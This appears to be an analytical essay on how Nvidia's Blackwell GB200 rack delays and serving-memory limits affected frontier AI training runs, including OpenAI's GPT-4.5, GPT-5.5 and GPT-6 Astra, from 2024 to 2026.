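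A fault also idles more chips. At Epoch AI's rate of one failure per H100 every 50,000 hours, an eight-chip server has a failure about every 260 days and a 72-chip rack would have one about every 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 chips has the same number of failures either way. But if a single bad chip or link takes its whole unit out of the run, the cluster loses 72 chips per failure instead of eight, and the operator has to keep spare racks at nearly $4 million each instead of spare servers at $250,000. Operators can reduce the damage by keeping the healthy part of a rack working, and good diagnostic tools help them do that.

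### Rack problems and volume shipments

Late in 2024, Liu and Gardizy reported in The Information's *Nvidia Customers Worry About Snag With New AI Chip Servers* that the racks were overheating. They wrote that Nvidia had asked its suppliers to change the rack's design several times in the preceding months, and that customers were worried about when they could use the racks. Huang denied that the racks had overheated in testing.

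The first racks probably reached customers in December 2024. That date comes from a weak source, a vendor's blog post titled *Complete Guide to NVIDIA B200 vs GB200 Deployment* by Introl, but it fits Nvidia's revised schedule and the complaints that followed. In January 2025 The Information, citing three people at suppliers and two customers, reported that the first shipments had overheated and that their chips had trouble connecting to each other. It said such defects weren't unusual in a new chip, but that these were delaying the data-centre plans of customers such as Microsoft.

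Reuters' *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports* (2025) said that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks and then cut some of those orders. Some customers planned to wait for a later version of the rack, while others meant to buy older chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell AI servers* reported that mass production of GB200 servers might slip to the second or third quarter of 2025.

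The large cloud companies were installing nearly 1,000 racks a week by the spring of 2025. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that by the end of that year Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the later GB300s, enough to fill about 27,000 and 21,000 racks. These are sales figures, and some of the chips were certainly still in boxes or unfinished buildings. Epoch AI also assumes that every chip went into a 72-chip rack, so the real number of racks may be lower.

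Even if the total is discounted generously, chips were no longer scarce overall. A cluster of 100,000 chips takes about 1,400 racks, so the GB200s alone could have filled 19 such clusters. A developer that still had no cluster of that size at the end of 2025 lacked a powered site, lacked working racks, or had spread its chips over other jobs.

In the summer of 2025, the main problem was getting the racks to work. Patel and Nishball wrote that August that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, and that even the most advanced operators couldn't. Developers were doing all their largest runs on H100s, H200s and Google's own chips. Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year, and judged that Blackwell was ramping up only slightly more slowly than earlier generations had.

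### Abilene and GPT-5.5

OpenAI put its first very large set of GB200 racks in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs the cloud. The site is the flagship of Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI announced in January 2025 to secure ten gigawatts of US capacity by 2029.

GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has publicly tied to the site. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI pretrained it from scratch, which it had not done since GPT-4.5 came out 14 months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* says that OpenAI trained the model, codenamed "Spud" internally, on Nvidia's chips.

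The dispute is about which part of GPT-5.5's training took place in Abilene. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that the model "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas", on GB200 systems. NVIDIA says it worked with OpenAI to bring up the first cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, which completed several large training runs. It describes GPT-5.5 as the product of "that infrastructure running at full strength".

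Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) of SemiAnalysis contradicted this in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* the day after the release. They wrote that the two companies had chosen their words carefully, that OpenAI used the Abilene cluster only for reinforcement learning, and that the training "never achieved that scale". They didn't give a source.

Both accounts could be literally true, since reinforcement learning is a form of training. OpenAI hasn't said whether it pretrained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a short section on training that covers the data and the use of reinforcement learning but doesn't mention hardware or a site. OpenAI's statement about Abilene came out five days after Kan and colleagues published their objection, but it still used the general word "trained". If OpenAI had pretrained the model there, it could easily have said so. This is only slight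 evidence for SemiAnalysis's account, because companies often say less than they could.

The timing also supports this. On 11 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at an event that OpenAI was training a model in Abilene that he hoped would become the best in the world. GPT-5.5 came out six weeks later. By then, Nvidia's engineers and the SemiAnalysis staff who tested it before release had been using it for a few weeks, so it must have been close to finished by early April. The training under way in mid-March was therefore probably the last stage. A press report of 24 March that OpenAI had only recently finished pretraining the model is hard to fit into this schedule unless "recently" meant a month or two earlier.

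SemiAnalysis is probably right that OpenAI used Abilene for reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether some of the pretraining also took place there. If OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 somewhere else, it most likely used H100s and H200s, which it could have had in large numbers well before 2026. Blackwell's delay would then have held up only reinforcement learning and serving such a large model to users.

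The 100,000 figure is also less significant for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Pretraining needs the whole cluster to work as one machine, but much of the work in reinforcement learning is running the model to produce attempts at tasks. Separate groups of racks can do this independently and send back only the results. A developer can therefore use 100,000 chips for reinforcement learning without solving the hardest problems of a single tightly connected run.

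### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the model came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch. Asked whether Astra was a new pretrain, he declined to discuss internal details or the model's architecture, but called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". The remark supports Kan and colleagues on one point, because it implies that GPT-5.5, which came earlier, did not train on more than 100,000 chips. It doesn't strictly contradict Nvidia, whose 100,000-chip cluster could have completed several large runs that each used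 100,000 chips or fewer.

Brockman's answer leaves open what the chips were doing, but he also said much of the compute went into safety and alignment, which suggests the number covers more than pretraining. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That makes a new pretrain likely, but OpenAI could write the same about a model built on an earlier one.

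Huang wrote on X that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". The figure refers to chips, which fill about 1,400 racks and draw roughly 170 to 185 megawatts before storage and building cooling. One sentence in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) mistakenly describes them as server racks. That many racks would hold 7.2 million chips, more than twice as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia had sold to all its customers by the end of 2025, and would draw at least 12 gigawatts. Huang also mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, or about 5,600 racks.

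In 100 days, 100,000 GB200 chips could do about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation (40 times GPT-4's training compute), or 1.5 × 10²⁷ in FP8 at 35% (70 times). OpenAI hasn't said how long Astra's run lasted or how it split the time between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the compute used in either stage could be well below these estimates.

### How long each chip took to reach 100,000

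The H100, which had no publicly known design flaw, provides a baseline for how long a new chip takes to reach this scale. Patel and Nishball imply in one place that its mass deployment began around January 2023 and in another that it began around May, so the table uses both dates. The table dates the first run on 100,000 H100s to October 2024, when xAI's Colossus was certainly in use, although the run may have started a few weeks earlier.

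| Step | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2022 | March 2024 |
| First systems | October 2022 | December 2024 |
| Volume shipments | January to May 2023 | About May 2025 |
| First known run on about 100,000 chips | About October 2024 | March to August 2026 |
| Months from announcement to volume | 10 to 14 | 14 |
| Months from volume to 100,000-chip run | 17 to 21 | 10 to 15 |
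| Months from announcement to 100,000-chip run | 31 | 24 to 29 |

For Blackwell, the range extends from March 2026, when Altman made his remark about Abilene, to the last month before Astra's release. If Nvidia is right that the cluster had completed several runs by April, the true date could be even earlier.

Even with its delay, Blackwell went from announcement to a 100,000-chip run at least two months faster than the H100 did. The delay shows up only in the time from announcement to volume, which was 14 months for Blackwell, zero to four months longer than for the H100. This is consistent with Patel and Nishball's view that the ramp was slightly slow.

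The delay looks longer when measured against Nvidia's own plan. If production had started in the summer of 2024 and ramped up from there, Blackwell would have shipped in volume around September, six months after its announcement. Volume shipments actually began about eight months later than that. But Nvidia's schedule was four to eight months faster than the H100's record, so a developer that had planned around the H100's pace would have lost at most about four months.

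The rest of the time went to work that would have been necessary even if Blackwell had arrived on time. Getting from volume shipments to a run on 100,000 chips took 10 to 15 months, as engineers built the site, connected the racks, fixed the software and learned to keep the cluster running. If Blackwell had launched on Nvidia's schedule and this work had taken just as long, the first such run would have started between July and December 2025.

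That counterfactual is probably too generous, because the buildings also had to be ready. Oracle took 16 months to go from breaking ground in Abilene to first operations. At that pace, a site started on the day Nvidia announced Blackwell would have opened in July 2025, two months after the racks were shipping in volume. The chip's delay would have had little or no effect on a developer with such a site. It did the most harm to companies that had finished buildings waiting, as Microsoft did in Arizona.

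The second stage was shorter for Blackwell partly because builders had already done it once. The comparison also understates Blackwell's progress, since a cluster of 100,000 GB200s has much more computing power than one of 100,000 H100s.

### Evidence that a developer postponed a run

No developer has said it postponed a particular training run because Blackwell was late, and no press report names such a run. The evidence is indirect, and the best of it suggests that developers used other chips.

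Reuters, again citing The Information, reported in January 2025 that Microsoft had planned to put GB200 racks with at least 50,000 Blackwell chips in one of its Phoenix data centres. As the delays appeared, OpenAI asked Microsoft for Hopper chips, the H100's generation, instead. *Nvidia's customers are reportedly facing delays, shares extend decline* (2025) adds that Microsoft switched to H200s, which left the site with far fewer Blackwell chips. The report rests on unnamed sources, but if it is accurate, OpenAI chose slower chips soon over faster chips later. This probably left it with less computing power, since 50,000 H200s have only 40% of the peak speed of 50,000 GB200s, and it may have trained a smaller model as a result.

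OpenAI's choice fits the waiting formula for a run of ordinary length. Waiting for Blackwell is worthwhile for a three-month run on Hopper chips only if Blackwell is at most 1.8 months away, which wasn't the case until about March 2025.

Only a developer planning a very long run had a reason to hold out, and it would have done badly. Suppose that in March 2024 it wanted a model that would take 12 months on its H100s, so that the longest worthwhile wait was 7.2 months, and that it could have as many GB200s as it had H100s. Here is what it would have faced at each piece of news:

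| Date of decision | Blackwell expected in volume | Finish if it starts on H100s | Finish if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | September 2024 | March 2025 | Late January 2025 |
| August 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 | Late June 2025 |
| January 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Late October 2025 |

Waiting looks better than starting each time the developer compares the two. But with racks available in volume from May 2025, a developer that kept waiting would have finished in late September at the earliest, nearly seven months later than if it had used H100s from the start. Spring 2026 is more realistic, since nobody could complete large runs on the racks that summer. Any developer that kept waiting would have a good reason not to disclose it, so the lack of a public admission doesn't prove that nobody did.

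Patel and Nishball's August 2025 report is good evidence that Blackwell's faults blocked large runs on Blackwell, but much weaker evidence that they blocked large runs altogether, because the same operators were finishing their biggest runs on other chips.

An exchange in the Stratechery interview comes closest to an admission. While Brockman was talking about Nvidia, the interviewer said he had heard of "a little bit of a hard pickup" that might have made it harder to get very large models out in time, though it was working now. Brockman answered "Yes, yes" and moved on to OpenAI's own chip design. He may have been agreeing with all of it or only with the last part, and the interviewer had suggested the idea, so the exchange is weak evidence.

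OpenAI has the longest gap, and there is a rival explanation for it. SemiAnalysis writes that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. It attributes this to pretraining problems that OpenAI has since fixed. If so, getting Blackwell racks on time would have helped OpenAI run reinforcement learning on a larger scale and serve bigger models, but wouldn't by itself have given it a better base model.

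## Why a large model also needs new hardware to serve it

After training a model, a developer has to run it for users, which is called serving. A training step processes millions of tokens together and can take two seconds, but a user waits while the model writes an answer one token at a time. The chips that trained the first models well beyond GPT-4's compute could serve such models only slowly or at high cost.

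Developers also have reason to delay training because a model earns money only once they have both the finished model and the hardware to serve it. If a run takes three months and the right serving hardware is nine months away, the developer can wait six months to start without delaying the launch, and may get better training chips in the meantime.

### What has to sit in fast memory

To write each token, the chips pass the latest part of the text through all the model's layers, which means reading the parameters (also called weights) from memory. An AI chip keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory right next to the compute die. Erdil (2025) calculates in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that an H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes of this memory. The same 80 gigabytes would take 1.6 seconds to arrive over the chip's network link, so the weights have to stay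 in the chip's own memory.

Each conversation also takes up memory. A language model compares every new token with all the earlier ones, and the chips store intermediate results for those earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. These stored results, called the KV cache, grow with the conversation. Erdil estimates that they take about 360 kilobytes per token for Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 36 gigabytes, almost half the memory of an H100. DeepSeek-V3 has a more compact design and needs about 6 gigabytes for the same conversation.

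Serving is cheap only if many users share the chips. Reading the weights takes the same time whether the chips are producing a token for one user or for each of several hundred. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 takes as long to read a parameter as to do the calculations with it for about 300 users, so with fewer users the arithmetic units are idle part of the time. But the chips also have to hold a cache for each conversation. Even with DeepSeek's compact cache, 300 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would fill 1.8 terabytes, nearly three times the memory of an eight-chip H100 server. Most conversations are much shorter, but the developer still needs plenty of memory beyond what the weights occupy.

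### Splitting a model across chips

According to SemiAnalysis, GPT-4 has about 1.83 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take 1,831 gigabytes, but an H100 server has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The developer therefore has to split the model across several servers, and the way it does this affects how fast each user gets an answer.

The simplest way to split a model across chips is a pipeline, in which each chip holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. Every token still has to go through all the chips in turn, so a pipeline lets the model fit in memory but doesn't make it faster. In an idealised example from Patel and Nishball, 16 Blackwell chips in a pipeline give each user 4.4 tokens a second. If all 16 chips instead work on every layer together, they read their shares of the weights at the same time, and each user gets 69.9 tokens a second.

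That example leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging partial results. They do this about four times per layer, or about 480 times per pass for a model with 120 layers. Using figures from Nvidia's software, Erdil estimates that an exchange takes at least 7 microseconds and that each doubling of the number of servers involved adds 10 more. These exchanges add up to about 4 milliseconds per pass on one H100 server and about 14 milliseconds across 16 servers, not including the time to move the data.

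The data also moves much more slowly between servers than inside them. When Patel and Nishball simulated GPT-4 on H200s, sharing each layer among more than eight chips raised the speed per user only from about 6.3 to 6.5 tokens a second and cut each chip's total output by 23%.

A GB200 rack lets 72 chips share a layer over fast links. Nvidia advertised that this made it 30 times as fast as the H200 at serving GPT-4. Patel and Nishball found that the gain shrank to about 18 times once they removed the advantage of the smaller number format Nvidia had used for the rack, and to less than 8 times with short prompts and longer answers. Even a fivefold gain would be twice the increase in peak speed. Smaller models benefit less. When SemiAnalysis tested M2.7, a much smaller model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, a GB300 rack produced tokens at between half and four-fifths of the H200's cost.

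### The largest model each system can serve

Nesov's 2026 estimates of model sizes turn these constraints into a limit on the number of parameters. They treat an H100 server or a GB200 rack as a scale-up system, a group of chips with links fast enough to share the work on each layer. If the model doesn't fit in one system, several systems form a pipeline. Nesov also assumes that:

- the weights fill half of the fast memory and KV caches fill the rest;
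- each weight takes 4 bits, or half a byte;
- each user should get up to 80 tokens a second, counting only the time to read memory (perhaps 60 in practice);
- speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, triples the speed.

At 80 tokens a second and three tokens per pass, a pass can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Let *t* be the time a chip needs to read all its fast memory and *N* the number of systems in the pipeline. Each system spends t/2 reading its weights. It also reads KV caches, but only for the users whose tokens are passing through it at that moment. Those are 1/N of all users, so this takes t/(2N). The whole pass takes

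N × (t/2 + t/(2N)) = (N + 1) × t/2

To keep this within 37.5 milliseconds, N + 1 can be at most 75 ÷ *t*, with *t* in milliseconds. Nesov puts *t* at 20 milliseconds for the H100, a little below Erdil's figure. That limits N + 1 to 3.75, so the pipeline can have at most two servers. For the GB200, *t* is 24 milliseconds, which limits N + 1 to 3.1, so the pipeline can have at most two racks.

If the weights fill half of the memory and each weight takes half a byte, a system can hold one parameter per byte of total memory. Two H100 servers have 1.28 terabytes, enough for about 1.3 trillion parameters. Two GB200 racks have 27.6 terabytes, enough for about 27.6 trillion parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27 trillion.

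| System | Fast memory (terabytes) | Time to read it (milliseconds) | Systems in the pipeline | Largest model (trillions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 chips | 0.64 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 |
| H200 server, 8 chips | 1.1 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 13.8 | 24 | 2 | 27 |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20.7 | 36 | 1 | 20 |
| Rubin rack, 72 chips | 20.7 | 13 | 4 | 83 |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but a lower limit, because reading all of that memory takes longer. The limits also depend on the assumed speedup from speculative decoding. If it only doubles the speed, which is closer to Erdil's estimate, a pass has to finish in 25 milliseconds, and the limits for the H100 and the GB200 both fall by half. The GB200's limit is about 21 times the H100's in either case.

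### How large a model the training clusters called for

The compute-optimal size is the model size that gives the best result for a given amount of training compute. A smaller model can't make full use of the training, and a larger one is trained on too little data. Most large models are now sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. The unused parameters need no arithmetic for that token, but they still take up memory.

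Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Nesov assumes 120 training tokens for each active parameter, based on Meta's results for Llama 3 and a later paper on sparse models. With *A* active parameters, the compute is therefore

6 × A × 120 × A = 720 × A²

For 2024 models, Nesov assumes three months of training in FP8 on 32,000 H100s, roughly what one building at Microsoft's Arizona site could hold. At 40% utilisation, the training run uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing by 720 and taking the square root gives about 530 billion active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, the model has 4.2 trillion in total, more than three times what two H100 servers can hold.

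| Models of | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal size (trillions of parameters) | Serving limit (trillions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | 1.3 (H100) |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 1.3 (H100) |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 | 27 (GB200) |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 | 20 (GB300) or 27 (GB200) |

The best model size grows only with the square root of compute, so with ten times as much compute, the best model is about 3.2 times as large. The GB200 increased the memory of a scale-up system 21-fold. On these numbers, the serving limit was a serious problem only in 2024 and in the part of 2025 before developers had enough GB200 racks.

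A developer could also stay under the limit by training a smaller model on more data. A model with 1.3 trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 205 trillion tokens instead of 64 trillion. That is about as much unique data as Nesov thinks is available, and the model would still learn less than one of the best size. Nesov suspects that OpenAI made roughly this trade with GPT-4o. If so, the serving limit led OpenAI to train a smaller model rather than wait.

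### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about three months before Nvidia's partners were shipping GB200 racks in volume. Nesov estimates that the model has about 7 trillion parameters, the compute-optimal size for a run on 100,000 H100s. At 4 bits each, 7.2 trillion parameters take up 3.6 terabytes.

The formula shows how fast different hardware could run such a model:

| Hardware | Systems | Most tokens per second for each user |
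|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 12 | 24 |
| B200 servers (Blackwell chips in groups of eight) | 5 | 44 |
| GB200 rack | 1 | 125 |

The twelve H100 servers contain 96 chips. At the ownership costs given earlier, $1.42 an hour for an H100 and $1.84 for a GB200, the servers cost about $136 an hour and the rack about $132. For about the same money, the rack could be five times as fast and has more than twice as much room for conversations. The two cost estimates date from different years, so the comparison is approximate.

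OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which were 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o (Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, 2025). The original GPT-4 also launched at high prices, according to Interconnects. It started at $30 and $60, and at twice that for the version that could handle longer texts. By early 2025, OpenAI was selling GPT-4o for $2.50 and $10.

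At first OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only to developers and to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" and said that OpenAI was "out of GPUs" but would add tens of thousands the next week, as TechPowerUp (2025) reported. OpenAI warned on launch day that it might not keep the model in its API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

Little public data is available on GPT-4.5's speed. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* rates it as "Medium", and Interconnects found that the slower pace took a moment to get used to. Nesov notes that if GPT-4.5 ran faster than 44 tokens a second before the racks arrived, it was probably smaller than the estimate.

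Less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5's launch, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* announced that the company would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July 2025. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and OpenAI said it did as well or better on many tasks at "much lower cost and latency". On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was still better at following difficult instructions and at graduate-level science questions. It stayed in ChatGPT for paying users, according to Ammon News.

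The price and the chip shortage fit the serving argument well, but the withdrawal fits less well. By July 2025 racks were shipping in volume, so OpenAI could have moved GPT-4.5 to them, cut the price and trained the model to reason. It never released such a version, and Nesov doesn't explain why. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, gave a different reason for the model's poor showing. He said that "pre-training isn't the optimal place to spend compute" because the smaller reasoning model o1 did better on most problems, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). If he is right, faster serving would have made GPT-4.5 cheaper but not much more attractive.

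### Speed and reinforcement learning

Slow serving also slows reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out its attempts at tasks before training can reinforce the good ones. An attempt at a hard problem can take around 50,000 tokens, which takes 35 minutes to generate at 24 tokens a second and less than 7 minutes at 125. If each round of training had to wait for the last one to finish, a developer could fit about 3,700 rounds into 90 days at the slower speed and about 19,000 at the faster one.

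Developers don't have to wait like this in real training. They can overlap rounds and, on slow hardware, run more attempts at once. But attempts from a single version of the model are less useful than the same number spread over many improved versions, so speed still matters.

Reinforcement learning needs far fewer racks than serving a popular model. A developer can therefore use its first GB200 racks to improve a large model and launch the model later, when it has more racks. This would be a sensible reason for OpenAI to have used its Abilene cluster for reinforcement learning on GPT-5.5, as SemiAnalysis says it did.

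### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Developers that didn't depend on Nvidia had large scale-up systems earlier. Since 2018, Google has shipped water-cooled racks that link 64 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, with copper, according to Patel and Nishball. By April 2024, one version of its fifth-generation TPU linked 256 chips with copper. Another version used optical switches to join groups of 64 into pods of up to 8,960 chips.

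Google's next generation, Trillium, has about 8 terabytes of fast memory in a 256-chip pod. Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra, which Anthropic uses, has about 6 terabytes. Both have less than a GB200 rack but around ten times as much as an H100 server. If they can read their memory about as fast as Nvidia's chips, a single system could hold 6 to 8 trillion parameters by Nesov's rule of one parameter per byte, well above the 4.2 trillion that suited the compute of 2024. But the chips in a TPU pod connect directly only to their neighbours, so sharing work among distant chips takes longer than in a GB200 rack.

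In late 2025 Nesov judged that Nvidia's systems were about a year behind for serving models with trillions of parameters, because too few GB200 racks were running. Google and Anthropic probably already had flagship models of that size, though this doesn't establish that their hardware let them scale up sooner. Nesov expected OpenAI to have enough racks for a larger flagship by mid to late 2026, and thought it might release one earlier with high prices or tight usage limits. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 roughly fits this forecast, but the company hasn't disclosed the model's size.

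Google's following generation, Ironwood, has about 50 terabytes of memory in its smallest 256-chip pod, two and a half times as much as a GB300 or Rubin rack. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra rack would have more than 100 terabytes. Nesov doubts that developers will have many Rubin Ultra racks before late 2028 or 2029, so the difference in schedules may return for models with tens of trillions of parameters.

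### Ways around the limit

GPT-4 is over the limit if the rumours about its size are right. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* describes OpenAI serving it on 128 chips in a pipeline of 16 stages with eight chips each, which is eight times as many stages as Nesov allows for H100 servers. SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI still reached human reading speed on A100s because GPT-4 is sparse.

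Long pipelines seem to have made GPT-4 more expensive to serve, but not impossible. According to the leak, GPT-4 cost three times as much to serve as an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, although GPT-4 probably uses only about 200 billion for each token. The higher cost came from larger clusters and lower utilisation. Nesov replies that long reasoning wasn't a concern in 2023, so OpenAI didn't need 80 tokens a second. By the same formula, seven H100 servers could have run the 4.2-trillion-parameter model at up to 39 tokens a second, much faster than people read. That would have been fast enough for a chatbot, but slow for a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers.

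Developers can also use several servers without a pipeline, by placing different experts (the blocks of parameters that a sparse model switches on and off) on different chips. DeepSeek serves its 671-billion-parameter model this way, on groups of at least 40 servers, or 320 chips. Nesov's estimate assumes that developers spread experts over chips only inside a scale-up system. Erdil explains that this can work across servers because each token goes only to the few experts it needs, so spreading the experts over more chips adds little traffic.

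In Erdil's model of serving costs, DeepSeek-V3 runs at 116 tokens a second on 54 H100s and GPT-4 at 61 tokens a second on 100 H100s, even with 16-bit weights. GPT-4's speed is about what Nesov hopes for in practice, though the model is 40% over the limit. Erdil concludes that memory capacity rarely limits serving on Nvidia's chips, because reading an H100's full memory takes so long that a developer who wants high speed has to spread the model thinly over many chips anyway.

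Erdil and Nesov therefore disagree mainly about whether chips in different servers can work together quickly enough on a very large model. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of the number of parameters, and halving the bits per weight cuts the delay per token by around 20%. Applied to GPT-4's 61 tokens a second, the rule gives about 60 on H100s for a 4.2-trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, and about 48 for a model of GPT-4.5's estimated size. Nesov's formula gives 39 and 24. Erdil's figures may well be too high, because his rule comes from models that aren't sparse, and DeepSeek-V3 is only about a sixth of the size of the 4.2-trillion-parameter model. Still, they suggest that H100s could serve models several times larger than 1.3 trillion parameters at a useful speed, though at a higher cost.

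GPT-4.5's price is also weaker evidence of a hardware limit than it looks. Interconnects guesses the model uses about 600 billion parameters per token, three times as many as GPT-4. Tripling Erdil's cost estimate for GPT-4 gives about $14 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of what OpenAI charged. That estimate assumes the chips always serve about 200 users at a time, and an expensive model may never attract that many. OpenAI may also have set the price high to limit demand while it was short of chips.

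The parameter counts are guesses too. Interconnects puts GPT-4.5 at 5 to 7 trillion and says this isn't based on a leak. Nesov's figure assumes that OpenAI chose the compute-optimal size for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but it probably had fewer. With 12 to 21 times GPT-4's compute, the middle of the range given earlier, the same formula gives 4.7 to 6.3 trillion parameters. All these figures are well above Nesov's limit for H100s, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on which one is right. It could be wrong if OpenAI deliberately made the model small.

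A developer can also avoid serving a large model by distilling it, which means training a small model on its output. The large model can write this output slowly on old chips, since no user is waiting for it. According to Interconnects, OpenAI probably distilled a later version of GPT-4o from GPT-4.5. The small model can't store as many facts as the large one. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-4o answered 38.2%. But distillation still lets a developer benefit from a large model before having the hardware to serve it, which weakens the case for delaying the training run. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 without waiting for the racks that would have served it best.

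## How much of the gap after GPT-4 hardware timing explains

Developers trained below the trend after GPT-4 partly because they lacked the hardware for larger runs and partly because they used the hardware they had for other work. Three quantities help separate these causes: the training compute expected from the trend of fivefold yearly growth, the most compute the largest cluster could supply in a run of ordinary length, and the compute leading models used. Hardware availability explains the gap between the trend and the cluster's limit, and developers' choices explain the rest.

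### Trend, cluster limit and actual models

The trend line starts at GPT-4's compute in March 2023 and rises fivefold a year. It reaches 8.1 times GPT-4's compute in mid-2024 (5^1.3), 40 times in mid-2025 (5^2.3) and about 280 times in September 2026 (5^3.5), when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

For the cluster limit, assume 100 days of training at 40% utilisation in BF16 or 35% in FP8. A model also needs post-training and testing before release, so its cluster has to be running about six months earlier. For a model released in mid-2024, the largest Nvidia cluster with a reasonably firm date was Microsoft's first Arizona building, with about 29,000 H100s:

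BF16: 29,000 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

FP8: 29,000 × 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

These are 4.6 and 8.1 times GPT-4's compute. In mid-2025, the largest cluster was xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s. For September 2026, the best published figure is Lee's December 2025 estimate that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in 90 to 100 days. Lee used 16-bit speeds, so the 8-bit (FP8) figure is about 1.75 times as high.

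The last quantity is the compute used to train leading models. Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models all date from mid-2024 and used about 1.8 times as much compute as GPT-4. For mid-2025 the table uses three times GPT-4's compute, a level most leading models stayed under. For 2026 it uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, estimated from the chips developers had because they disclosed almost nothing about their runs.

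| Release date | Trend | Cluster limit, BF16 | Cluster limit, FP8 | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Mid-2025 | 40 | 16 | 28 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 280 | 70 | 123 | 60 |

All figures are multiples of GPT-4's training compute. The part of the gap due to hardware is the trend divided by the cluster limit, and the part due to choice is the cluster limit divided by the models' compute. Multiplying the two parts gives the whole gap.

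| Release date | Whole gap | Hardware, BF16 | Choice, BF16 | Hardware, FP8 | Choice, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Mid-2025 | 13 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| September 2026 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 38% of the gap in mid-2024 if developers trained in BF16, and for none of it if they could train equally well in FP8. In mid-2025 it accounts for 35% with BF16 and 14% with FP8, and in September 2026 for 90% and 53%. In the two years when people talked most about a slowdown, developers' choices explain more of the gap than hardware does in either format. BF16 may be the fairer assumption for a run that started in early 2024, because developers were still learning to use FP8 on their largest models.

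The mid-2025 row uses a cluster that only xAI had. OpenAI's largest site then had about 58,000 H100s, enough for 9.2 times GPT-4's compute in BF16 or 16 times in FP8. If that site set the limit, hardware accounts for 57% of the gap in BF16 or 35% in FP8. OpenAI could train across several sites, as it did for GPT-4.5, so its real limit was somewhat higher.

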